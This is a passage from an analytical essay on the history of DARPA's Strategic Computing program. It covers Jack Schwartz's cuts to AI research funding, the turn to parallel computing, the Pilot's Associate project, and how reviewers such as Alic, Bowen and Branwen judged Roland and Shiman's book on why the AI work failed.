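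Many contractors remembered Schwartz's reviews with horror. On his first trip to the West Coast, he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall and had each research leader stand alone at the other end and justify their project in fifteen minutes or less. Fikes called it "Kafkaesque". Frederick Hayes-Roth of Teknowledge recalled that Schwartz had come into office with "his knife out".

At Carnegie Mellon, Schwartz asked the researchers to show what they had achieved in three years. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, and Raj Reddy led a half-hour presentation with measurements of progress in speech, navigation and language. Schwartz replied that he saw no improvement, because he "didn't see any new ideas".

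Schwartz's review was unfair, at least about speech, where Carnegie Mellon had quadrupled its system's vocabulary in under two years. He had asked the researchers for progress but then judged them on originality. Even so, speech and Navlab both gained funding in his budgets.

Edward Feigenbaum had more reason than most to resent the cuts, since expert systems were his own field, but he thought Schwartz had treated him fairly, and the two stayed on friendly terms. His account doesn't contradict the stories about the dining hall, but it suggests that Schwartz's manner varied and that at least one leading victim of the cuts did not see them as a vendetta.

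Robert Simpson, a program manager for AI at DARPA, fought the cuts. He compiled a list of more than eighty AI systems that were in use or had reached the prototype stage. He also said that the price of a single B-1 or B-2 bomber would pay for AI research for a decade. Schwartz was unmoved. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official, had supported the cuts and pressed for more, but Simpson persuaded him to restore much of the basic AI program's funding for 1991.

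Simpson had a good argument for continuing to pay for useful systems, but it didn't address Schwartz's main objection. Eighty successful programs could still be eighty separate pieces of clever programming. To refute Schwartz, Simpson would have needed to show that the methods used in one program had made the next easier to build.

### From intelligent machines to fast ones

Soon after Schwartz arrived, Squires proposed a five-year effort to build computers that could perform a trillion operations a second. The plan kept the structure of Strategic Computing but left out the AI. Squires asked for $30 million in 1988, rising to $110 million by 1991. He didn't get that much at first, but Schwartz moved money from AI and the military applications into software and other support for parallel machines.

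In 1989 Squires wrote a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing that treated machine intelligence as part of software instead of a separate part of the program. DARPA never released it. In 1991 the agency split its computing office into separate hardware and software offices, and Congress passed the High Performance Computing Act. DARPA's new goals were "grand challenges", large scientific problems that mostly required calculation. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, and DARPA gave Congress no formal account of what had become of the program's original aims.

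High-performance computing also had problems. In May 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, criticized DARPA for overemphasizing hardware when software was still too primitive to make massively parallel machines useful. Thinking Machines, the company that DARPA had done most to promote, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. In *Computer technology*, his 2003 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic notes that 90 percent of the company's computers had gone to federal agencies or defense contractors. Schwartz was right that hardware was advancing faster than AI, but DARPA was creating much of the demand for massively parallel machines.

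### Would more money have saved the AI work?

Expert systems seem to have run into trouble before the budget cuts that some people in the program blamed for its disappointments. Funding for expert systems grew until 1988, but Roland and Shiman write that by 1986 the goal of general-purpose AI systems was already beginning to look too ambitious. By the time Schwartz arrived, DARPA had renewed the contracts of both companies developing expert-system shells, but neither could claim a breakthrough.

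The explanation that the AI winter stopped the work is more convincing for vision, which needed fast parallel machines and people who could program them. Squires's cuts fell on the software for those machines. But shadows, low sun and dirt on the road regularly misled the robot truck's vision system, and a faster computer running the same program would not have fixed that.

Officials probably did stop promising work in one case, the Pilot's Associate, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots that was to consist of five cooperating expert systems. In March 1988 a team led by Lockheed gave an impressive demonstration. DARPA, under political pressure to deliver products, then moved the project out of Strategic Computing and told the developers to aim for something low-risk that could go into an existing aircraft. A more conservative software design replaced the flexible one. Officials called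 the final demonstration in 1992 an "unqualified success", but Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, considered it a failure. Lizza had a stake in the original plan, and the first demonstration doesn't prove that the full system would have worked. Still, the project was improving when DARPA changed its goal, and Schwartz's theory of AI had nothing to do with the decision.

### The verdict of the book and its reviewers

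Roland and Shiman say that the program "failed for want of connection", meaning that its managers never joined the separate pieces of research into one system or agreed on how to do so. Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, wanted to develop general technology and see what applications it made possible, while Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted military applications to determine what researchers developed. Both had left by the end of 1985, and their successors kept changing the plan. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme.

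The applications also started at the same time as the research meant to supply them. Their builders therefore had to use technology that was already available, and had little reason to wait for inventions that might never come.

But Roland and Shiman undermine their own verdict. On the first page of their conclusion, they argue that research programs do not differ from the technological systems they produce, since both depend on connecting the parts. On the last page, they write that research "works differently" from a project like Apollo, whose parts were already within reach, because the components in research "want more than connection. They want invention." If that's true, better managers could not have connected the parts of a general intelligence, because some of the parts did not exist.

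In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, Gwern Branwen takes this second view much further, arguing that AI in the 1980s had neither enough computing power nor any methods that could have made good use of it. Computers later became far faster than DARPA had hoped, but nobody found a way to use that speed to build a general expert system. This is better evidence than anything available in 1987, because the failure can no longer be blamed on slow computers alone. It is also consistent with Schwartz's claim that the algorithms were at fault.

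But Branwen goes too far in saying that the people had little to do with the failures. The Pilot's Associate and the Navy's FRESH are counterexamples. FRESH succeeded partly because its developers worked beside the officers who used it. Management made a difference when the components were good enough to build something useful, but it could not have produced a universal shell.

Alic complains that Roland and Shiman never give a plain verdict, and their two incompatible accounts of research support this. He also says they neglect the technology, which is fair for expert systems, where they misunderstand inheritance, but less fair for the robot truck, whose algorithms they describe in some detail. His complaint that they do not compare the program's funding with earlier spending is only partly right, because they do give the planned increase in DARPA's AI budget. He is more persuasive when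 he says that calling the whole program a failure would be misleading, since it combined research, development and military applications with no common measure of success. The AI projects are easier to judge because many of them had numerical targets.

Jonathan Bowen, a professor of computing, is readier to say that the program failed. In Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), he criticizes the book as inward-looking because it leaves out the European program Esprit and Britain's Alvey. The omission matters more than he suggests, because if programs with different managers met the same obstacles, the obstacles were probably technical. The book's one foreign comparison fits this explanation. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers for AI, had frightened Congress into supporting Strategic Computing, but it did not overtake American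 AI either.

Bowen also wonders what DARPA might have achieved by supporting computer networks instead of AI. But DARPA was already funding network research separately, and Barry Leiner, who managed that research, kept it out of Strategic Computing to avoid the politics.

### Schwartz and the systems that learned

The later history of AI supports about half of Schwartz's diagnosis. Ted Senator, who compares the expert systems boom with the current one in *Implications for AI Research*, attributes today's boom mostly to large language models and related models for tasks such as vision. These are neural networks, which learn from examples rather than relying on rules supplied by an expert. They generally improve with more data and computing power, which Branwen points out expert systems never did. Related networks now recognize speech and help cars drive themselves, so Schwartz seems to have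 been wrong to expect that each kind of reasoning would need its own specialized system. He was right that the leading AI methods of 1987 would not scale, but neural networks, which would, already existed. Branwen cites neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that the computers and datasets of the time were both thousands of times too small, and that researchers had some details of the networks wrong.
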